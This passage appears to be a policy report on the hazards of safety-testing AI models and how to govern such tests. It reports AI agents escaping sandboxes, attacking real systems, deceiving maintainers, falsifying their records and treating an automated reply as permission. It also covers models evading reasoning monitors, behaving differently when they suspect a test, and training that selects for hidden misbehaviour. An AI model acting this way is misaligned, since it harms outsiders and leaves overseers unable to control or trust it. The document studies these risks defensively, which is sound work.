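| Models that only look safe | Test material has entered training data, and some models behave slightly better when they recognise a test |
| Spread of dangerous capabilities | An agent under test published malicious code, and testers have described ways around safeguards |
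| Pressure from competitors | No clear case |

A developer might learn from a rival's safety results that it is falling behind, then cut its own testing short to catch up. This is hard to check, because the developer is unlikely to admit why it did so. Public benchmarks already show roughly who is ahead, so rivals probably learn little more from safety results unless they see them before a release.

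### Information that helps an attacker

A test of dangerous knowledge usually includes correct answers, and anyone who obtains the test can train a model on them. Attackers could also train models on hacking exercises. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, and similar tasks could train an agent to do it.

Testers also develop methods that attackers would like to have. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for generating *universal jailbreaks*, which get past a model's safeguards on many requests, even in the best-defended systems. Describing such a technique helps developers repair the weakness but also alerts attackers to it. Which side benefits more depends largely on how quickly the developers act. They can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

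Even a result without details may help an attacker. Shevlane and colleagues repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that someone could build one. The comparison fits a test that reveals an entirely new kind of attack, but it fits less well when a test shows that a model can explain a laboratory procedure specialists already know. That result would still help an attacker choose a model, but this is much less useful than learning that a new weapon is possible.

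Deeper tests add considerably to this risk. A screening test may record only that a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Red-teaming can produce complete instructions, though these may contain mistakes that a novice wouldn't notice. Experts who grade the instructions identify what works and what doesn't, so a transcript with their notes is more useful to an attacker than the model's output alone.

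It is hard to tell how often attackers have benefited from test material. The clearest leak so far is the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to a public registry, but in that case the model itself did the damage.

Keeping test material secret also makes mistakes harder to find. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise red-teaming reports because they are too short for others to reproduce the tests, but they accept that the plan for an uplift trial can expose dangerous methods. They therefore want government institutes to hold such plans in restricted archives. That would protect the methods, but fewer people could spot mistakes like the empty file that made o1 appear to be scheming.

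### Models made dangerous for testing

Testers who retrain a model to find the worst it could do may end up with a more dangerous model than they started with. Shevlane and colleagues compare the most ambitious work of this kind to *gain-of-function* research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study it. They are less concerned about testers who only apply well-known methods, which an attacker could use anyway.

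How much a thief would gain depends on what is already public. Anyone can download gpt-oss, so a thief who stole OpenAI's retrained versions would mainly save the cost of retraining it. Stealing the test version of a closed model would also give the thief the underlying weights. But the thief could get the same weights by stealing the ordinary version, and a skilled thief could probably remove its refusals. The test version of a closed model is therefore dangerous mainly because it is one more copy to protect. If thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing any given copy, and the risks are independent, a second copy roughly doubles the chance that they steal at least one.

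The 2026 disclosures described above raise doubts about security, though they don't report the theft of a test version. OpenAI's agents had administrator rights over a shared server for more than a week before the company discovered the break-in.

Protecting a model's weights is less useful if others can rebuild the model from a description. In October 2026 AISI reported on whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. Where they can, publishing the method for making a dangerous test version could be almost as bad as letting its weights leak.

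Testing a protection can also mean undoing it. AISI found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data for open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the protection. To check this, testers have to try to restore the missing ability, and if they succeed, they have created the model that the filter was meant to prevent.

Most of this risk comes from confirmatory tests, because screening tests normally don't modify the model. Some deeper tests don't add to the risk either. Switching off an external filter creates no new weights to steal, and the models made to sandbag in AISI's auditing game performed worse than the original unless the prompt contained their password. But retraining a model to excel at biology or hacking is much closer to gain-of-function research.

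### Effects on later models

Researchers publish test questions and transcripts, and companies collect text from the internet to train new models, so new models learn from old tests. The tested model itself learns nothing lasting, because a test doesn't normally change its weights.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, early versions of the model sometimes repeated invented details from an earlier test as though they were real. In that test, researchers had placed an older Claude model in a fictional scenario where its developer was retraining it to obey harmful requests. They published the transcripts, and some entered Opus 4's training data.

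Contamination can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model has memorised answers. It can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model has learned from published safety tests how a well-behaved model should respond. Shevlane and colleagues also feared that a developer might deliberately train a model to pass an outside audit, as Volkswagen programmed cars to cut their emissions during official tests.

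It is unclear how much stray text would do harm. In 2025, work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that *data poisoning*, the planting of harmful text in training data, may be easier than researchers had believed. But attackers design such text to have an effect, whereas any harm from an old test transcript would be accidental.

If a test's scoring program accepts cheating and the developer also uses the test for training, the model is rewarded for cheating and may continue to cheat in other work. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's research model, which was rewarded in some training runs for going out of bounds. It is harder to say how much this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had also trained the model to be highly persistent.

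Tests can influence later models even if nobody trains on them. Suppose a developer tries 100 ways of training a model. Eighty produce good models, ten produce models that misbehave openly, and ten produce models that misbehave only when they think nobody is testing them. A test catches nine of the ten models that misbehave openly and none of the others, and the developer drops the nine methods that produced them. The test has helped, because the share of methods that produce bad models has fallen from 20% to 12%, or 11 of the remaining 91. But ten of those 11 produce models that hide their misbehaviour, and repeating the test won't find them.

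Shevlane and colleagues worried that, over the long run, this selection would favour training methods that produce deceptive models. This is still conjecture, and the size of the effect depends on how common hidden misbehaviour is to begin with.

A confirmatory test adds little to these risks if testers keep its tasks private. But if a model fails and the developer trains it on the same tasks until it passes, the test has become training material and the developer needs a new one.

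### Harm to testers and participants

Red-teamers may spend weeks getting AI models to produce violent or abusive material. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that when the British government proposed allowing tests for child abuse imagery, it planned for a group of experts to support the researchers' wellbeing, because the work could affect them emotionally. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often testers are harmed. The nearest evidence comes from content moderators, who review similar material for social networks and have reported lasting psychological harm.

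Confirmatory tests probably put more strain on testers than screening tests do. A program can score a screening test without anyone seeing the content, but expert red-teaming and hand-grading require people to read or look at it.

AI agents may also learn about the people testing them. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is fairly harmless in a sealed sandbox, but an agent that could also reach the internet might contact or impersonate the operator.

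Some tests work only if the people involved don't know what is happening. Google DeepMind developed a game called Make-me-say, in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. In 2023, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. These deceptions were minor, but they still misled someone for the sake of a test.

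Persuasion studies can have a larger effect, because they succeed by changing participants' beliefs. In December 2025, AISI published large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so some participants may have come away with false beliefs unless the researchers corrected them afterwards.

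Successful participants in an uplift trial learn new skills. The novices in the Boston laboratory trial practised techniques related to making viruses, but the tasks were harmless and few people completed the core sequence, so the trial probably added very little danger. Tasks closer to real weapons work would predict the danger better, but they would also teach participants more of what an attacker needs to know. Screening tests avoid this problem because they have no human participants.

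### Could testing harm the system itself?

The harms of testing include harm to the AI system itself if three premises are true. The first is that anything that can have good or bad experiences deserves moral consideration. The second is that some AI systems have such experiences, or soon will. The third is that some tests, such as long sessions of abuse, threats of deletion, or retraining against a system's stated preferences, would be bad for a system that has such experiences.

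Most of the disagreement is about whether AI systems could have experiences at all. One view is that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a computer could in principle be conscious. Another is that consciousness depends on being a living organism, so skill with language would not produce it. No accepted test would settle the question.

A model's behaviour is weak evidence of whether it has feelings. In the welfare assessment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the model tended to avoid harmful tasks when it had a choice, and wrote as if distressed when users kept demanding harmful content. But models learn from huge amounts of human writing about distress, and developers then train them in how to talk about themselves, so a model might write this way whether or not it felt anything. Models' reports are also unreliable on matters that testers can check,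 such as whether they cheated.

Even if a system has experiences, it is hard to say which of them are bad, or who is having them. Deleting one copy might harm nobody if identical copies continue, or it might end a separate being's existence. A threat of shutdown in a fictional scenario might frighten the system, or the system might only be acting out a part.

A large number of runs can make a small probability seem important. Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests covered 141,006 runs. If each run had a 1% chance of involving suffering, the expected number of runs with suffering would be about 1,400. With a chance of one in a million, it would be 0.14. The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody has good evidence for any particular figure. The uncertainty is mostly about whether models of this kind can suffer at all, so the true number could well be either zero or very large.

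If systems can suffer, a confirmatory test might be worse for them than a screen, because it is more likely to involve hostile prompting, retraining or changes to their internal activity. Reading old transcripts would do them no harm. But if the harm depends on total processing, a broad screen with thousands of runs could be worse than a short confirmatory test. The argument is strong enough to justify easy precautions, such as ending an abusive session once the testers have their answer, but it seems too uncertain to justify cancelling a test that could protect people.

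### When the test itself is a crime

Confirming that a model can produce child sexual abuse imagery may itself be a crime. Under British law, creating or possessing such images is illegal, however they are made. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from December 2025, explains that this prevented developers and child-protection organisations from testing directly whether a model would produce them. Most companies relied on indirect methods, which AISI calls imperfect.

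Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describes one kind of indirect evidence that a model can produce this material. Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology to protect children, suggests that a model that can make pictures of children and pictures of naked adults can combine the two. A developer can test for each ability separately without producing an illegal image.

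It is less clear that removing one of the two abilities makes a model safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, works with a team that filtered out about 94% of the training data for a given concept, such as images of children. In preliminary results, the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. A developer that relies on such filtering could therefore get a false negative.

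The indirect check works as a screening test. The direct test that would confirm its result is illegal, so almost all the legal risk comes from that second stage.

The British government decided to change the law for this reason. As a Home Office minister, Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a repair had worked. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, lets the government create a legal defence for authorised testers. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

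The Act protects testers only after the government makes regulations that create the defence. The government can attach conditions, with fines for testers who break them. The testing provisions were not yet in force when the Act became law. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the power could also allow organisations to possess programs built to generate abuse images, to find out what the programs can do.

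American federal law has no exception for producing illegal images during research or testing. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, writes in CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem* that this leaves companies with a dilemma. They can try as hard as an offender would to make their models produce such images and risk prosecution, or avoid these tests and risk leaving weaknesses for offenders to find. Arkansas exempts good-faith testing from its own law, but that doesn't protect testers from federal charges.

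A national exemption would also carry risks, because offenders might pose as testers and careless testers might leak the images they made. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it.

### The danger left by an avoided test

David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red-teaming if it were clearer which parts of the work were legally risky. Thorn instead depends on partners who have permission to handle the material, and waiting for their feedback slows its work.

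The harm that goes undiscovered when tests are avoided is harder to measure. Pfefferkorn's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok gained an image and video editor in December 2025. Users asked it to undress real women and children in photographs, and it often did. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

But fear of legal consequences can explain only part of that failure. xAI could have lawfully tested whether Grok would undress a consenting adult in an image. It also left the feature available after the abuse became public, when it no longer needed a test to know about the problem.

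According to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026), analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 6,310 AI-generated child abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. The rate nearly tripled. Debi Fry of the research institute Childlight, which has found an even steeper rise in reports of AI-related abuse, cautions that better detection and reporting may account for some of the increase.

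These figures do not show how many of the images would have been prevented by more testing. Many of the images come from open-source models whose training data included pictures of real abuse, and better testing by the large AI companies would not have stopped those.

Avoiding other hazardous tests can do similar harm. If a developer won't retrain its model because someone might steal the result, it can't find out what a thief could do by retraining the ordinary version. If it won't run hacking tests without safeguards, an attacker may be the first to discover how capable the model is. Skipping a test does no harm if the system is safe, or if the developer would take the same precautions whatever the result. It does the most harm when a dangerous system looks harmless and the test would have changed the decision to release it.

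## Under what conditions should a risky test go ahead?

After the break-ins of summer 2026, some testers paused hacking tests. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It paused outside tests of unreleased models for several weeks and internal tests only briefly, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. AISI also paused its highest-risk hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, announced that most evaluation work could resume.

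Pausing tests protects outsiders, but new models keep coming out during the pause. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, while AISI's pause was still in force. Testers therefore need conditions under which a dangerous test is acceptable. Each safeguard below is meant to prevent a particular failure, but most also make the test less like a real attack.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in realism |
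| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted network access | Agents reach real systems | Real attackers can search the web and download tools |
| Checks of the environment beforehand | The sandbox has an opening nobody has noticed | Little, though checks take time |
| Tasks known to be solvable | Agents look outside the test for a solution that doesn't exist inside it | Testers can't explore problems that nobody has solved |
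| Explicit limits on scope | Agents misjudge what they may attack | Real attackers set no such limits |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Harm continues until someone reads the records | A run may end before the agent shows all it can do |
| Full simulation | An agent's misbehaviour reaches real people | Invented people and systems may be unconvincing |

### Closing off the test environment

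Anthropic set out its reforms on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside testers must now run Anthropic's models in hardened sandboxes with no internet access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic also moved its own high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and began blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

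An offline sandbox still needs software, and OpenAI's agents escaped through the server that supplied it. Testers can do without such a server if, before a run starts, they copy everything the agents might need into the sandbox. The agents then can't fetch a tool that the testers didn't anticipate.

A compromise is to let agents read web pages but not send anything. This is difficult because even a request for a web page sends information to the server. Anthropic's agents used link-shortening services to get information past restrictions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

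Anthropic also wants outside testers to look for openings in the sandbox before the real test begins. The testers must have the model itself search for flaws, under close human supervision. This makes sense because the sandbox has to hold that particular model, which may find flaws that people miss. But a model trying to escape could hide a flaw it found, so its report that there are none shouldn't be the only check.

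AISI's newest hacking test shows that careful people can miss a mistake. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, but a mistake in a router's settings let the tested models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first.

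Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that all the runs took place with internet access turned off. The router mistake therefore distorted a measurement but put nobody outside the test network at risk. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from one starting position outside the network and one inside it.

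Testers have to repeat some checks before every run. Irregular invented a company whose name turned out to match a real website's. It now wants a systematic check of names before each run, because a web address that was free when testers wrote the scenario may be registered by the time they use it. Testers could avoid the problem with addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. But those endings would also reveal to the model that the company is fictional.

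### Possible tasks and clear limits

Agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test were far more likely to discuss unsolved tasks on their message board than solved ones. An agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to look for another way. Anthropic now requires outside testers to confirm whether their tasks are possible.

This rule is hard to apply to the most informative tests. AISI did not plant a route through Zero Energy, so it could not know in advance whether a model would find one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. If AISI had planted a weakness to guarantee a solution, success would have shown less about the models' ability to find a way in by themselves.

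Testers who need an unsolved task can compensate by sealing the environment more tightly, as AISI did. They can also let an agent report that it has found no solution, and reward an honest report more than solving the task by forbidden means. Some agents may then give up on tasks they could have solved, which would make the model look less capable than it is.

Limits on scope specify which systems the agent may attack and by what means. AISI's July instructions had no rules on how to use the internet. Clear limits make a test safer. They also make its results easier to interpret, because an agent that crosses a clear limit can't plausibly have misunderstood its task.

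However, a model that follows a limit may skip an attack it could have carried out, so the test may underestimate what a criminal could do with the model. If testers enforce the limits through the network and not only in the instructions, they can let the agent try anything within them.

### Live monitoring and the power to stop

After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, called in response for real-time oversight and warned that detection after the fact would not be enough. AISI has since added live monitoring, which its July test lacked.

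Anthropic's new monitor can act faster than a person. CNA reports that it looks for agents that aggressively probe or try to escape their environment, or that unexpectedly get online. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts someone. Speed matters because Mythos 5's malicious package spread to real systems within about an hour.

In a hacking test, real breaches are hard to tell apart from the attacks that the test permits. A sealed sandbox makes this easier, because any traffic leaving it is a warning sign, whatever the agent is doing. Suppose that one run in 10,000 involves a breach, and that a monitor of outgoing traffic always catches it but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs. The monitor would raise about ten false alarms for each real one, few enough for people to investigate. If testers allow open internet access, outgoing traffic is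 normal and no longer helps them spot a breach in this way.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are less dependable than monitors that watch the network, which don't rely on what the model writes. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence so far comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring.

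An alert is of little use unless staff have decided in advance how to respond to it. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. A rule agreed before the test could require them to stop whenever an agent contacts a system that isn't on the list, even if the test seems close to a valuable result. OpenAI included stop conditions in the review of outside testing that it announced on 4 August.

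Stopping runs early can also bias the results. If the most resourceful agents set off the alarm most often, the completed runs will make the model look less capable than it is. Testers can recover some of the lost information by recreating the situation in a simulation and letting the agent continue there.

### What a simulation can show about real behaviour

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Mythos 5 had attempted one against a real project in July. This time the developers, accounts and code projects were all simulated, and the filters that normally block hacking were off.

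Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used false accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the agents to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Clear limits in the instructions are therefore worth having, but testers can't rely on them alone.

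Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused, so close supervision might have prevented some of these attacks. But people often leave agents to work alone, and then an agent that treats a vague answer as consent is dangerous.

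The rate of 29.2% can't simply be carried over to real systems. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Let *q* be the share of runs in which the model believes its surroundings are simulated, *a* its attack rate in those runs, and *b* its attack rate when it believes they are real. The measured rate is then

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

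Suppose *q* is 60%. If the model attacks in 45% of the runs it believes are simulated, *b* must be 5.5% to give a total of 29.2%. If it attacks in only 10% of those runs, because it suspects someone is watching, *b* must be 58%. These values are invented, but they show that the same measurement could come from a model that rarely attacks what it thinks are real people or from one that usually does.

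Replays of earlier incidents gave mixed evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when its notes described the target as real, while newer Claude models did harm only after calling their surroundings simulated. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thinks it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, referring to Astra.

In the live test in July, GPT-5.6 Sol completed no supply-chain attacks in 35 runs with real internet access. If its true rate were the 6.3% seen in the simulation, the chance of seeing none in 35 independent runs would be about 10%. The two results are compatible, but the tasks differed, and 35 runs are too few to show whether the simulation exaggerated the danger.

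Comparing models may be more reliable than relying on any one model's rate, because an unrealistic feature of the simulation affects all of them. The comparison could still mislead if the newer model is better at recognising simulations. OpenAI's findings also seem to contradict AISI's ranking, since OpenAI reports that, overall, Astra tends to break security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

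Both findings could be correct. AISI drew on earlier incidents to create situations in which models were known to misbehave, whereas OpenAI's claim covers a range of evaluations. A model could improve on average and still be worse in one kind of situation. AISI's result is more relevant to deciding whether to give Astra a hacking task with live internet access, because AISI's situations are more like that task.

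OpenAI added a similar caution to its results on 9 September. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI likewise says that a full assessment requires finding new kinds of failure, which nobody yet knows how to do well. A bad result in simulation is therefore a much stronger reason to keep a model away from real systems than a good result is to give it access.

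### Should agents under test have live internet access?

Since August, testers have disagreed about how much internet access to allow. Anthropic bars it for outside testers of its models. AISI has tightened its controls. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may miss what they could do.

An offline test can give a false negative if a model fails only because it can't download a common tool. If the developer releases the model because of that result, criminals who use it with the tool may harm many more people than any test would have. Live access can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. According to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026), the July agent sent real people files intended to make them run malicious code. AISI had never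 seen a model target real people in this way, and it based its later simulations partly on what it learned.

One argument against live internet access is that people outside the test may lose data or time so that testers can learn something. This can happen even when the test isn't about hacking. UA.News reports that Anthropic's agents exploited weaknesses in websites, including some run by American government agencies, when they were only supposed to find resources online. One sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal agent evaluations until it is confident that it can control and track what the agents do. It is dropping some of those evaluations or moving them offline.

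Zero Energy weakens the claim that a serious hacking test needs the internet. The two Astra models started without login details and built or repaired their own tools as they went. A model that can do this is less limited by being unable to download tools. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Most of what made Zero Energy unrealistic was on the defenders' side. The network had no security team to respond to the attack, no real users, and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. Giving the attacker internet access would not have made any of this more realistic. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can now reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

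Offline tests are less conclusive when a model fails. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but it might have with help from the internet. Live access is therefore easiest to justify after a model fails offline, if testers can name the resource it lacked and a different result would change what the developer does. Even then, testers can often put a copy of the resource in the sandbox. After July, it is hard to defend connecting a persistent model to the whole internet with its safeguards off just to make a routine test more realistic.

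Web browsing tests are the difficult exception, because a copy of a few thousand pages is a poor substitute for the changing internet. Testers can leave the model's normal safeguards on during these tests, since they usually measure how well the product works rather than how much damage it could do.

### Who should approve the test?

The developer knows its model and systems best and can decide quickly. Outside testers also need quick decisions. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release, which leaves no time for a committee to consider each one. But a developer gets most of the benefit from a test and bears only part of the harm, and with a launch date set, it may consider a delay worse than a small risk to strangers.

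OpenAI's framework gives the company some responsibility for harm during testing, because it requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level even during development. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says these safeguards must cover the model's own unauthorised actions as well as misuse by people. The company still decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

Developers can also restrict or refuse tests by others. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope and handles testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also review isolation, the handling of login details, monitoring and incident reporting. These are the right subjects, and a developer has good reason to refuse a careless tester. But a company could also cite safety to refuse a test that might embarrass it. This would be harder if it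 had to explain each refusal in writing and let someone outside the company read the explanation.

Independent reviewers have less to gain from a launch. They would need enough access to check the environment themselves, since a reviewer who relied on Irregular's belief that its test was offline would have approved the test. They would also need an agreed standard. Irregular is preparing a white paper on safe testing, and OpenAI plans to contribute. On 12 October, AISI published its own view of the most urgent technical practices for developers.

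A government can go further than either, because it can bind every company and legalize a test that would otherwise be illegal. But its decisions may also depend on matters unrelated to safety. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it relies on voluntary agreements with the developers.

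Being part of a government does not guarantee that a tester will be careful, either. AISI belongs to the British government, and it chose the permissive design that led to the July incident. A government that authorises risky tests should therefore have someone other than the testers decide whether each test goes ahead.

Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer. Guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health require any institution that does certain kinds of genetic research with the agency's support to have a biosafety committee. At least two members must have no other connection with the institution, and they represent the surrounding community, which would suffer if something escaped.

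In October 2014 the American government paused funding for certain gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced an additional review of projects that might produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could do the work safely, and whether a safer method could answer the question equally well.

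That last question suits AI testing particularly well, because testers can often use a sealed copy of a network as the safer method. The review's outside members are worth copying too. But the special review covered only research funded by the health department, and it examined only a few projects in its first years. The policy has also proved unstable. In May 2025 a presidential order halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. A condition on public funding would have little effect on AI companies, which pay for most of their own tests.

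AI testing also moves faster. A virology project may last for years, while an AI developer can run thousands of tests in a week, so reviewers could approve a type of set-up and leave the individual runs to the testers. A developer might approve a sealed test on its own if someone outside the testing team had checked the seal. Live access without the usual safeguards would need approval from outside reviewers. Any major change to the model or the environment would end the approval, to avoid what happened at AISI, which had accepted open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough.

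### People who never agreed to take part

Volunteers in a laboratory trial agree to take part, and a company that hires hackers to test its defences gives them written permission. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code had given no such consent. Testers could not have asked for it beforehand, because they did not know whom the agent would choose.

Testers could recruit volunteers to run a realistic software project in a closed environment. The volunteers would agree beforehand that an agent might try to deceive them at some point over several months. Companies already test their staff in much the same way with simulated phishing emails. The volunteers would probably be more suspicious than ordinary maintainers, so the test might underestimate how often deception works. That would hardly matter if the aim were only to learn whether an agent attempts deception.

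When a test reaches an outsider, the tester should tell that person or company quickly. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could contact at first had noticed the break-in. Victims need to know when it happened, what the agent saw or changed, and which accounts and passwords are no longer safe, so that they can replace any stolen passwords.

Outside testers also need to tell developers about incidents. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about its incident. AISI stopped its runs on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, the day before both published accounts. Six days may be a reasonable time to work out what happened, but AISI could have sent a short warning first, because agents using the same models could still have been dangerous in other tests.

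The British government plans to make some reporting compulsory. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and the review of serious AI incidents. Near misses are important because they give time to act, as with OpenAI's June alert, which came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The law's effect will depend largely on which organisations it covers and how it defines an incident.

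### Records and liability

A testing company may discover months after running its tests that one of its environments was faulty, and must then work out which tests used it. A commentary in SC Media recommends keeping a dated record of every run that lists the version of the test software, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards. The record should also show whether the run shared equipment with other customers' tests, and where the evidence is stored.

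The record has to describe the actual environment, not just the intended settings. In Anthropic's case, everyone believed there was no internet access, so a note of the intended settings would have recorded the same error. An automatic check at the start of each run, with its result stored alongside the transcript, would have shown that there was access. It would also have made the later search more reliable, since Anthropic at first overlooked the runs that contained the fourth break-in.

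Testers should keep these records where the agents can't alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify theirs. Good records also help victims reconstruct an attack. Hugging Face, for example, recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions from a break-in at the company.

SC Media's commentary also proposes two contract terms. The first would require a testing company to warn every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. The second would let customers ask the company to check their past runs for the fault. Smaller customers would gain most, because large developers tend to get this information already.

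Contracts between developers and testers do not protect outsiders, who have to rely on the general law. The main hacking offences in Britain and the United States require intent or knowledge, so a tester whose agent breaks into a company by accident has probably not committed one. The victim could sue for negligence, but would have to show that the tester took too little care and that this caused the loss. The tester would now find it much harder than before July 2026 to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

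Lawsuits also work badly for small losses. A volunteer who spends an evening dealing with false accounts has a real grievance, but not one worth taking to court. *Strict liability* would make testers pay for damage even if they had been careful, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. It would also give testers a reason to choose the safest method available, without a regulator having to specify one.

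The burden would be heaviest for small independent testers, who might stop running dangerous evaluations. Developers could pay instead, since they need the results to release their products. But a developer that pays for a tester's mistakes will want more control over how the tester works, which makes the test less independent. Compulsory insurance would leave the tester in charge and still compensate victims, though insurers would have only a handful of incidents to base their prices on.

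## Where should the threshold for confirmation be set?

Sealing the sandbox and compensating victims make a deeper test more acceptable, but the test may still not be worth running. A developer with a worrying result may already know enough to restrict the model, or the danger may be so improbable that the developer should release the model without more tests.

The *confirmation threshold* is the probability of danger at which a confirmatory test is worth running. The *action threshold* is the probability at which the developer, having finished testing, should treat the danger as confirmed and restrict the model. A 3% probability of danger can be high enough to justify a test but too low to justify restricting the model.

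### When is a second test worth running?

Doctors have had a method for setting this threshold since Pauker and Kassirer (1980) published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. A doctor who suspects a disease can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test and treat only if the result is positive. Pauker and Kassirer derived two probabilities of disease that separate these choices. The test is worth its risks only if the patient's probability of disease falls between the two. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is lower, and treat without testing if it is higher.

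A developer can likewise release a model, restrict it, or test it and act on the result. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and *C* the loss from restricting a safe one. The test has sensitivity *s* and specificity *q*, and *r* is the total loss from running it, including delay and expected harm. Assume for now that restricting a dangerous model prevents all of *L*.

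| Option | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Release | *pL* |
| Restrict | (1 − *p*)*C* |
| Test and act on the result | *r* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*C* |

The last line has three parts because the developer always pays for the test, sometimes releases a dangerous model that passed, and sometimes restricts a safe one that failed. Testing is better than release if

*r* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*C* < *pL*

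Moving every term with *p* to the right gives *r* + (1 − *q*)*C* < *p*(*sL* + (1 − *q*)*C*), so testing is better than release when

*p* > (*r* + (1 − *q*)*C*) / (*sL* + (1 − *q*)*C*)

The same steps show that testing is better than restriction when

*p* < (*qC* − *r*) / (*qC* + (1 − *s*)*L*)

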